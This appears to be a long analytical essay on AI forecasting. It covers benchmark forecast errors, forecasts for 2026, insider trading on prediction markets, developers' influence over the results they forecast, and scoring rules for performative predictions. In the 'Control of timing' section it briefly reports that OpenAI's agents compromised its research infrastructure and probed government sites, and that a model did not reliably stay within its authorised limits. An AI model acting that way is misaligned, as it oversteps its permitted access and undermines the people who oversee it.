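The next table gives the absolute error in log-odds for the median forecast and for two persistence baselines, one using the scores when the survey opened and the other using the best reported scores after OpenAI announced o3 in December. It leaves out RE-Bench, which has no fixed maximum. On that benchmark, the median forecast missed by 0.03 and persistence by about 0.5.

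| Benchmark | Median forecast | Persistence, survey opening | Persistence, after o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.55 | 1.24 | 0.51 |
| Cybench | 1.03 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld | 0.57 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath | 0.03 | 3.52 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.54 | 2.25 | 1.38 |

The median forecast's average error was about a quarter of the first baseline's and two-fifths of the second's. But on SWE-bench Verified, repeating o3's reported score would have been slightly more accurate than the median forecast when measured in log-odds, though slightly less accurate in percentage points.

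That baseline is open to dispute. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% as a valid record because the model had five attempts at each problem and their rule allowed one. The best valid score in late December was 62%, which would give persistence an error of 0.95. Respondents who still worked from the lower score of 55% should have pulled the median down, but it was too high anyway.

The FrontierMath forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement are more fairly scored separately. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 people on the leaderboard forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median was about 30 points too low, which puts it at roughly 10%, and that the later group's was about 10 points too high, at roughly 50%. In log-odds, the earlier group's error was about 1.8, compared with 3.5 for the persistence baseline,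 and the later group's was about 0.4, compared with 0.8. Each group's error was therefore roughly half that of the baseline available to it, which is a more believable measure of skill than a miss of 0.7 points.

The later group, like others who followed FrontierMath closely, seems to have read too much into one jump. Epoch AI's reviewer had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% that year, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. The Metaculus users' median of about 66% was also too high. Some of these forecasters may have started from OpenAI's figure for o3, which was higher than Epoch AI's.

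### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and covered topics including benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion. One question asks how quickly METR's time horizon is doubling, using the best-fitting trend at the end of the year. In a Manifold market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders have put the chance of a doubling time below four and a half months at about 70%. If METR replaces its tasks with a clear successor of comparable difficulty, the new tasks will count. A rule like this was probably unavoidable, since the old tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models.

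Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys regularly. Forecasters estimated the length of the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. This is a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, so the times are shorter. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public.

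On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Unless METR revises the figure, the experts can be right only if the record rises very little in that time.

The panel's longer forecasts look odd beside these. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The increases from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and from 3.4 to eight hours are each about 1.2 doublings, but the experts' medians imply that the first takes about eight months and the second three or four years. Many of the experts may expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters' date was 2028, which fits their short-term forecast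 better.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, despite overestimating the best score on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. On 14 January 2026, she published more detailed forecasts in Planned Obsolescence. She predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes. She also predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169, in line with its recent growth of about 15 points a year.

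Within two months, she thought the first of these forecasts was too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, far above her 80th percentile from January. By then she was working for METR, and she doubted that her colleagues could build tasks hard enough to measure a horizon that long. Her January forecast may therefore turn out to be wrong by an amount that nobody can measure.

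Cotra also chose ten tasks that AI could not yet do. She gave five about an 80% chance of becoming possible by the end of 2026 and the other five about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Field | Task given 80% | Status | Task given 20% | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
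| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film good enough for a festival | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

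Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her tally is weak evidence of this. If each task had the same chance of success on every day of the year, her January forecasts implied that by mid-August AI would have done about three of the 80% tasks and 0.6 tasks from the other group. It had done two or three from the first group and at most one from the second.

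The mathematics paper was hard to judge. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that the systems could write a publishable paper about one. Cotra decided that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", because she had been thinking mainly about the mathematics. She was judging her own forecasts, with a lot of help from two AI models that disagreed about the birthday party, but her decision on the mathematics paper counted against her, because she had given it only a 20% chance.

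### Do the errors run in one direction?

The largest misses on language benchmarks have nearly all been underestimates. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MATH once and MMLU twice, and both groups in the persuasion tournament were too low on average. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were too low by 20 and 12.6 points, while the one clear overestimate was 7.1 points too high.

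But forecasters have erred in both directions. Metaculus users overestimated FrontierMath by 25 points. Cotra overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025 and underestimated the time horizon for 2026, so lowering her 2026 forecast to correct for her 2025 error would have made it less accurate. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than people who expected them later, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant.

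General caution about technology doesn't explain the underestimates either, because the persuasion tournament's participants were far too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Cotra and Piper describe a 2016 survey in which AI researchers overestimated how fast machines would improve at games and robotics, and underestimated how fast they would improve at language. Hypermind's forecasters also overestimated progress on the altered pictures. So forecasters may underestimate progress mainly in language models, which improved quickly in the years when most of these forecasts came due.

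We can't easily tell whether forecasters have learned from this, because Hypermind's professionals in 2021 and AI Digest's readers in 2024 had different knowledge, incentives and software, and answered questions about different benchmarks. A proper test would ask the same people similar questions every year. The expert panel comes closest, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey.

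### From benchmark scores to revenue and risk

Respondents to the 2025 survey also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, Cotra predicted about $17 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

The survey had again given people an outdated starting point. It put existing revenue at $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, while Epoch AI thinks the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline explains roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from expecting too little growth. A forecast of no change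 would still have been far less accurate, since revenue ended up at more than six times the survey's starting figure.

By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to only about 0.6%. This was the only numerical question on which a forecast of no change was clearly more accurate than theirs.

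Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in each of four areas by the end of 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and Epoch AI counts the other three increases as having happened. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

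That verdict depends on the weapons question. Without it, the average score would be 0.14, which is quite good. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its definitions. Respondents who gave the question a low probability often argued that models were unlikely to invent new kinds of threat. But under the original definition, the level would also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that condition.

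Accuracy on short-term questions has not predicted views about long-term danger either. In the persuasion tournament, the experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts had also been more accurate about AI benchmarks, but that is not strong evidence for their extinction estimate. Across individual participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks. Its accuracy scores covered all 38 questions, including those about hydrogen and nuclear weapons. A comparison based only on the AI questions might give a different result, but it would be very noisy because there were so few of them.

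## How can forecasters change the results they predict, and what can be done about it?

Very few of the people who forecast the best FrontierMath score for 2025 could influence it. A developer that forecasts its own model's score can change how the model is trained, how it is tested and when the result is published. Other insiders can't change the score but learn it early. Either advantage can let someone forecast accurately without any particular insight into how AI improves.

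### Early knowledge and influence

Registering a forecast early protects well against inside knowledge, since nobody can know a score before someone has run the test. But it doesn't protect against influence and may make it worse, because a developer that announces a target a year ahead has a year to work towards it.

US regulators have had to make the same distinction in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* describes the four cases the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has brought so far. In one, a Google engineer allegedly saw the company's annual list of most-searched people before publication and traded on it. Prosecutors put the profit at more than $1.2 million (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). The engineer is not accused of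 altering the list.

In another case, the former congressman George Santos allegedly traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, which was up to him. The commission charged him with manipulation over misleading statements he had allegedly made about his plans. It did not charge him with insider trading, because the information was his own and he had breached no duty by using it. The case has since settled.

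By the same reasoning, an employee who bet on an AI company's secret launch date could be guilty of insider trading, while the company itself might not be if it made the same bet. Polymarket, a large prediction market, has rules that cover both cases. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) dates them to March 2026. They ban trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, or on tips from someone who owes such a duty. The Defiant reports that they also ban trading by anyone with enough authority or influence to affect the outcome.

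### Bets on company secrets

In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. The company had recently updated its policy to ban this explicitly, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026).

The suspicious trades that journalists described concerned company events, not benchmark scores. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which follows a report in WIRED, cites an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales that flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. Neither Semafor nor Gizmodo connects the flagged accounts to the dismissed employee.

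Insiders could exploit benchmark scores in the same way, because developers usually test a model before they announce it. The honest course for a forecaster who learns a score early is to withdraw, as one entrant in the 2022 contests did after learning GPT-4's MMLU score.

Insiders' trades probably make prices more accurate, and some people think the trades are useful. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has said the market gives people a financial incentive to reveal what they know. But the information often comes too late to help anyone. All 13 of the browser accounts opened in the 40 hours before the launch, so the public got less than two days' warning. And if a price moves because a trader has already seen a score, its accuracy is no evidence that anyone could have predicted the score.

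Betting bans are worth having, but they are hard to enforce. National Law Review reports a federal prosecutor's warning that employers who can monitor brokerage accounts may not see trades on these newer markets. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, including banks and law firms, and found that few had explicit rules. Bans also don't cover larger financial interests, such as company shares. An employee with $2 million of shares gains $100,000 if a good benchmark result raises their value by 5%.

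Forecasters should disclose their employer, shares and bets, any unpublished results they have seen, and any decisions they can affect. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had an unusual kind of influence over the 2025 survey, because he was in charge of deciding how the questions resolved and how to score the answers. He therefore committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, which removed most of the reward for doing well. Three of his colleagues appeared under their own names, in 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413. There is no sign that he favoured them, and other organisations' published scores settled most of the benchmark questions. A judge from outside the project would still have been better, because readers can learn from a disclosure that bias is possible, but not how large it is.

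### Control of the system

A developer whose model is falling short of a forecast can change the training recipe, repeat a run or train the model on material that resembles the benchmark. Few companies would repeat their largest training run just to match a prediction, but the last stages of training are much cheaper, so a team could run the final stage several times and publish the result closest to the forecast. A match would then prove much less, as it does when someone tries many curves on one result.

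A company can train towards a benchmark without cheating. If it has promised 80% on a programming test, it will naturally buy more programming data, and its model may become better at programming. But the result then depends on the company's effort as well as on how predictably models improve with scale. An outside tester can check whether the improvement extends beyond the benchmark by giving the model a second programming test that the company did not know about. If the score on the announced benchmark rises by 20 points and the score on the second test rises by 5, much of the gain is probably specific to the announced benchmark.

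The most direct safeguard is for the developer to fix the training recipe before the run by publishing or sealing the model design, the list of training data, the compute budget and the stopping rule. The developer also keeps a log of every run, including failures, as Marin does publicly for its main runs. Readers can then see how many attempts came before the published result.

Both measures have weaknesses. Developers learn how to improve a model during a long run, and few would finish a worse one just to keep a forecast valid. The people who keep a log can also leave runs out. A developer that rents its computers could let an auditor compare the log with its bills. If the logged runs account for only 60% of the rented hours, the auditor should ask what the rest were for. This check is much weaker for a company that owns its data centres, because the company keeps the usage records itself.

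### OpenAI's research intern

A forecaster can set a target, work towards it and judge whether it has been met, as OpenAI did with its "automated research intern". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Fortune (2026) noted that the metrics were the company's own.

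OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published a good deal of evidence that its researchers depend on such systems. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July.

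The usage figures are weak evidence for the claim. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. OpenAI could raise it by encouraging staff to run more agents.

Success rates are more relevant, but the definition doesn't include one. A system might qualify whether it completed one in ten multi-day tasks or nine in ten. The definition also doesn't limit how much help the system can have. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but a critic with a stricter idea of an intern could use the same evidence to reject it.

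OpenAI also had to decide how to count successes. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each session, and the company left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. If 50 out of 100 sessions succeeded, 20 failed and 30 were uncertain, the success rate would be 71% without the uncertain sessions and 50% if they counted as failures. OpenAI discloses these exclusions and calls its measurements preliminary. Still, nobody outside the company could have said in October 2025 exactly which findings would make it announce a failure.

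OpenAI and outside researchers could still set a better test for the March 2028 goal. The researchers would write 40 tasks that each take a skilled person several days, and keep them secret. Both parties would agree now on the required success rate and the number of permitted interventions, and people with no stake in the company would mark the work.

### Control of the test

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath became controversial soon after the company announced o3's score in December 2024. On the discussion forum LessWrong, a user complained in the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. The user believed that most of them expected that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

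Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed much of the complaint. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI acknowledged it should have told contributors more, and promised to disclose funding and access from the start in future.

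OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. It had little time to do so, since the benchmark was only a few months old. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the 50 held-back problems. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI was still developing those problems at the time.

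Training on the solutions would be the worst abuse of such access, but a developer could gain an advantage more innocently. A team that tests each new version of its model on the benchmark and keeps those that do well will slowly fit the model to those problems, even if none of them enters the training data. This is the same mistake as repeatedly adjusting a forecasting method after a backtest.

Hidden problems are the best protection, but 50 are too few to detect a modest advantage. Suppose the open and hidden sets are equally hard, and a model's true success rate is about 25% on both. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points between its scores on the 250 open problems and the 50 hidden ones, so a developer that had raised its score on the open problems by eight points would probably escape notice. With 250 problems in each set, chance could still easily produce a gap of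 up to about eight points, so the test would still not be very sensitive.

Hiding only the solutions also gives less protection than hiding the problems. A developer with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them, or write similar ones for training. Even secret problems reach the developer when an outside tester gives them to a model that runs only on the developer's computers. According to the LessWrong post, companies are unlikely to search their records for test questions. A contract forbidding the developer to keep the questions would help, though outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance.

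Secret access also affects forecasters who can't influence the result. Anyone predicting the best FrontierMath score in November 2024 would have wanted to know that one leading developer could already see most of the solutions. Epoch AI knew this but couldn't tell them because of its agreement.

### Control of timing

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its best models several times in 2026 for safety reasons. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions.

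In late September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had paused training again. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

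Suppose someone predicted in August that by the end of October OpenAI would release a model that scored higher than GPT-6 Astra. The forecast will probably fail, even if GPT-6.1 Astra has already beaten that score inside the company. The failure would be evidence about OpenAI's safety decisions, but very weak evidence about how fast its models were improving.

A company could use its control over release dates to protect its reputation, though there is no reason to think OpenAI arranged these delays to affect anybody's forecast. If a new model fell short of a public prediction, the developer could delay the release, cite safety and try again. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from a sincere pause. The developer could also release an unfinished model to meet a deadline.

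One remedy is to base the forecast on compute instead of a date. A prediction about the first model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP stays open during a pause and resolves when somebody trains one. Resolving it requires the developer to disclose its training compute, which leading companies now rarely do. Another remedy is a conditional forecast, which applies only if stated conditions hold. The AI Futures Project, for example, makes some of its forecasts on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

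### What counts as a slowdown

A condition such as "if there is no slowdown" needs its own resolution rule. OpenAI's figures show how a vague rule could give different answers depending on which computing is counted. In the week after the August restrictions, computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the training work OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

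A forecast conditional on OpenAI keeping its total training compute steady would therefore have stayed in force even as work on its best model fell by more than half, while a forecast conditional on no model being restricted would have become void. The condition should specify which model or class of models matters, and how large and how long a cut must be to void the forecast.

Even a precise condition can distort a forecaster's record, because developers are more likely to pause when a model is unexpectedly capable. Suppose a new model has an even chance of being strong, with a score of 80%, or ordinary, with a score of 60%. The developer has a 60% chance of pausing its release if the model is strong and a 10% chance if it is ordinary. Before anyone knows which it is, the expected score is 70%. But if there is no pause, the chance that the model is strong drops to 31%, and the expected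 score is about 66%.

A forecast of what will happen if nobody pauses differs from a forecast of what would have happened if pausing had been impossible. In the example, the first is 66% and the second is 70%. Readers usually want the second, but only the first can be checked against published scores. Someone who says 70% will look too optimistic over many such forecasts, because pauses often void the ones that would have come true.

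A good way round this is for forecasters to give the chance of a pause and two forecasts of the score, one in case the pause happens and one in case it doesn't. One of the two will apply as long as somebody publishes a score. Readers can also judge how well the forecaster predicted the pause.

### Moore's law as a target

A forecast can also change the outcome because people read it. Researchers call such a forecast performative, and Moore's law is the best-known candidate in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten more years, taking the number from about 60 to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years.

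From the early 1990s, the US chip industry turned the trend into a published roadmap, later an international one, that set out what each generation of chips would need and when. No company makes everything required for a new generation, so the firms that build the printing machines, purify the chemicals and write the design software all have to be ready at about the same time. A shared date makes it safer for each of them to invest.

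Some evidence suggests that the roadmap sped up chip development. The 1994 edition forecast chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001, but the 1997 edition moved the date forward to 1999, when they did arrive. Companies could see the schedule their rivals were working to and had good reason to try to beat it. The engineer Carver Mead, who is usually credited with naming Moore's law, thought the law depended on people's belief that progress would continue, because that belief led them to put in the effort. The history also fits a simpler explanation, that the 1994 forecast was too conservative.

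Other evidence suggests that publishing a target has a limited effect. The doubling had begun before Moore wrote about it. The cost of solar panels fell at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades before their makers had a comparable roadmap. The chip industry also fell far short of its own published roadmap on processor speed, despite strong incentives to meet it. In 2001 it predicted clock speeds of about 11.5 gigahertz by 2010, but ordinary processors stayed below 4 gigahertz, mainly because faster ones produced too much heat.

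The roadmap probably helped companies coordinate on advances that were already physically possible. Nobody can say how much time it saved, because there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare it with.

Belief in AI scaling could work in the same way. If companies expect larger models to be worth the money, they will buy more chips, and the best scores will rise sooner. This would help fulfil the calendar claim that scores rise at a steady rate over time. It would do much less for the claim that loss falls predictably with compute. A published forecast might inspire engineers to improve the recipe, but if the recipe and budget are fixed, the final loss doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely, since a credible forecast that a model will be dangerous may lead its developer to restrict it.

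Sealing a forecast is a good way to keep it from becoming a public target. But a sealed forecast can't be used to warn the public or help suppliers plan, and the developer's own staff may still know the number and work towards it. An organisation with many forecasts could choose at random which to publish and which to seal, then compare the errors of the two groups. This would measure the effect of publication directly, but it would require dozens of fairly independent outcomes, and benchmarks are likely to supply fewer than that in a year.

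### A parallel forecast from outsiders

Another safeguard is to ask people who can't influence the result to forecast it on the same day as the developer. They should have all the information the developer used, including the results of its small runs, the planned compute and the benchmark version, and should submit their forecasts before seeing the developer's.

Suppose the developer predicts 75% and the model scores 74%. If the outsiders also predicted about 75%, then the shared data were enough to make the prediction, and the developer's control probably mattered little. If the outsiders predicted 60%, the developer may have known something it did not share, been better at forecasting, or pushed the score up afterwards. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that the shared data alone don't explain the developer's success, so the next step is to check the log of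 runs.

Marin's public data make this kind of comparison fairly easy, as *Meta Models* showed, though only in hindsight. Commercial developers would have to share confidential results, perhaps with a few outsiders under a secrecy agreement.

Outsiders can also anticipate a company's influence on the result. If the company nearly always reaches its announced targets, a sensible outsider who knows the target will give it as their forecast, and close agreement will not be evidence about scaling. Outsiders should therefore forecast the result of the frozen recipe and, if they wish, make a separate forecast for the finished model.

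### When a forecast is really a plan

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between a plan and a prediction with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both lists include butter and the man has bought margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote down.

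A developer's forecast is more like the shopping list if the developer would respond to bad early results by changing the project until it reached the number, and more like the detective's list if they would finish the run as planned and report a miss. So it helps to ask in advance what the forecaster will do if the model is behind schedule halfway through. Marin's registered prediction for its largest Delphi model came with a fixed recipe, so we can reasonably treat it as a forecast rather than a target.

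OpenAI's research intern was a plan, and the company calls it a goal. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported in March that the company had made the full researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. A plan can still be informative, because a company that commits money and staff to a date probably believes the date is achievable, and it knows much more about its own systems than outsiders do. But it may also be trying to impress investors or recruits, so the announcement alone is modest evidence that the date is achievable.

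A developer reaching its own target is weaker evidence than a correct forecast by an outsider, but missing the target can be stronger evidence than reaching it would have been. Suppose a company announces a score it will reach by December. If its methods are good enough, it has a 90% chance of reaching the score. If they aren't, it still has a 30% chance, because it can train towards the benchmark or choose a generous harness. Reaching the score is then three times as likely if the methods are good enough, but missing it is seven times as likely if they aren't. The missed clock speeds were informative for the same reason, since the industry wanted faster chips and had years to make them, but had run into a real obstacle.

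A developer may miss its target because it changed its plans rather than because it reached the limit of its methods. It might shelve a model for safety reasons or move its computers to a more profitable product. The developer should record its reasons when it makes such a decision, because an explanation that first appears after the deadline is much less credible.

A resource limit can turn part of a plan back into a forecast. Almost any well-funded company can say that it will reach a score eventually. It takes more risk by predicting that it will do so with a stated amount of compute and number of runs, because reaching the score with three times the compute would then count as a miss. OpenAI could add such a limit to its goal for March 2028, along with a cap on the hours of human help per research task.

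## Can a scoring rule keep an influential forecaster honest?

Disclosure and outside testing can expose a forecaster's influence over a result, but the forecaster may still gain by using that influence. A better scoring rule might remove the gain. Researchers have found rules that remove it, or nearly remove it, when the forecaster can influence the result only through the published forecast. The problem is much harder when the forecaster is a developer that can also retrain its model.

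### Can a public forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy accurately in public, because people would react to the forecast and change the outcome. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, replied that a forecaster could allow for the reaction. Suppose that publishing a probability p makes the true chance of the event R(p). The forecast is accurate if R(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of R.

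A fixed point is a forecast p that equals R(p), the true chance once that forecast is made. One exists if R is continuous, which means that the true chance never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. For a single probability, the proof uses the difference R(p) − p. At p = 0, the difference is zero or more because the true chance can't be below 0. At p = 1, it is zero or less because the true chance can't be above 1. Since the difference can't jump, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

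If the probability of an outcome doesn't vary continuously with the published forecast, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a developer will restrict its new model if the published chance that it passes a hacking test is above 50%, and that the model will fail if restricted and pass otherwise. A forecast above 50% then guarantees a failure, and a forecast of 50% or less guarantees a pass, so no forecast matches the actual chance of passing.

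Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing the published number partly at random. If the forecaster published 50% half the time and 51% the other half, the model would pass half the time, so the forecasts would look almost perfectly calibrated but be useless. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass very demanding calibration checks and still explain none of the variation in results. Forecasters using this method also have to learn from many repeated forecasts, and benchmarks produce few independent outcomes a year.

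Even if a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that finding it requires knowing R, including how much people will believe the forecast. A developer, for example, would need to know how many engineers and how much money its announcement would attract.

### Why the Brier score rewards exaggeration

Suppose a developer publishes the chance p that its next model will score above 80% on a coding benchmark by June. Suppose also that a confident forecast attracts staff and investment, so that the true chance is 0.5 + 0.3p. The true chance is then 50% if the developer publishes 0%, and 80% if it publishes 100%. The forecast equals the true chance only at the fixed point, where p = 0.5 + 0.3p, which gives p = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714.

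If the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) decides the developer's reward, its expected loss is

(0.5 + 0.3p)(1 − p)² + (0.5 − 0.3p)p² = 0.5 − 0.7p + 0.4p²

The expected score is lowest at p = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, where the true chance is 0.7625, so the developer does best by overstating the chance by about 11 points. The exaggeration also raises the true chance by about 5 points, from 71.4% to 76.3%.

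As before, the expected loss is the sum of the event's unpredictability and the forecast's inaccuracy. With R for the true chance, it is

R(1 − R) + (p − R)²

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumed that R, the event's chance, was fixed, but the developer can also improve its score by pushing R away from 50%, which makes the event more predictable. Moving the forecast from 0.714 to 0.875 reduces the part of the expected score due to unpredictability from 0.204 to 0.181 and adds only 0.013 for inaccuracy. The total falls to 0.194, and a lower Brier score is better.

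A small exaggeration barely reduces accuracy, because the error is squared. If the developer raises its forecast one point above the fixed point, it gains about 0.0013 in predictability and loses about 0.00005 in accuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call improving a score this way "steering", as opposed to learning about the world as it is.

### Fines for dishonest forecasts

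One remedy is to fine forecasters who misreport. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), the true chance of the event after publication is αp̂ + (1 − α)p, where p is the chance before publication, p̂ is the forecast and α is the forecaster's influence. The coding example is the case where p = 5/7 and α = 0.3. A dishonest forecaster pays a fine if caught by an audit, which is more likely the further p̂ is from p.

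Chan proves that no strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice in this model, however large the fine, unless the true chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. This is again because small lies are rarely punished. If the chance of getting caught is the squared distance between p̂ and p, a forecaster who overstates by one percentage point has only a one in 10,000 chance of being fined. Larger fines reduce the exaggeration but don't eliminate it. In the coding example, a fine equal to the worst possible Brier loss lowers the best report from 87.5% to 76.0%, and a fine ten times as large lowers it to 72.0%.

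Chan solves this by paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audit. The forecast then affects the forecaster's pay only through the risk of a fine, so the forecaster does best by being honest. But a flat fee gives the forecaster no reason to work hard on the forecast, and the auditor must in effect already know the true chance.

For a benchmark forecast, an auditor could compare the published probability with the developer's internal forecasts and the results of its small runs. If the developer's budget assumed a 70% chance of success and its press release claimed 88%, the case for a fine would be strong. But a developer that expected an audit could easily make its internal documents match its public ones. There seems to be no published case of a developer agreeing to such a fine.

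### Better rules for yes-or-no questions

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point. They show that if the true chance responds smoothly to the forecast, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. They also give a limit on the error. Let L be the most that the true chance can move for each point the forecast moves. Under the Brier score, the best report differs from the true chance by at most

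L × |p − 0.5|

In the coding example, the limit is 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.1125, exactly the size of the exaggeration. Readers who can set an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can use it to calculate the largest possible exaggeration. If L is 0.3, a published forecast of 60% can be off by at most 3 percentage points.

If the question has only two answers and we know L, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules. The following is a simple version, in which higher scores are better.

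Score if the event happens: e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p)

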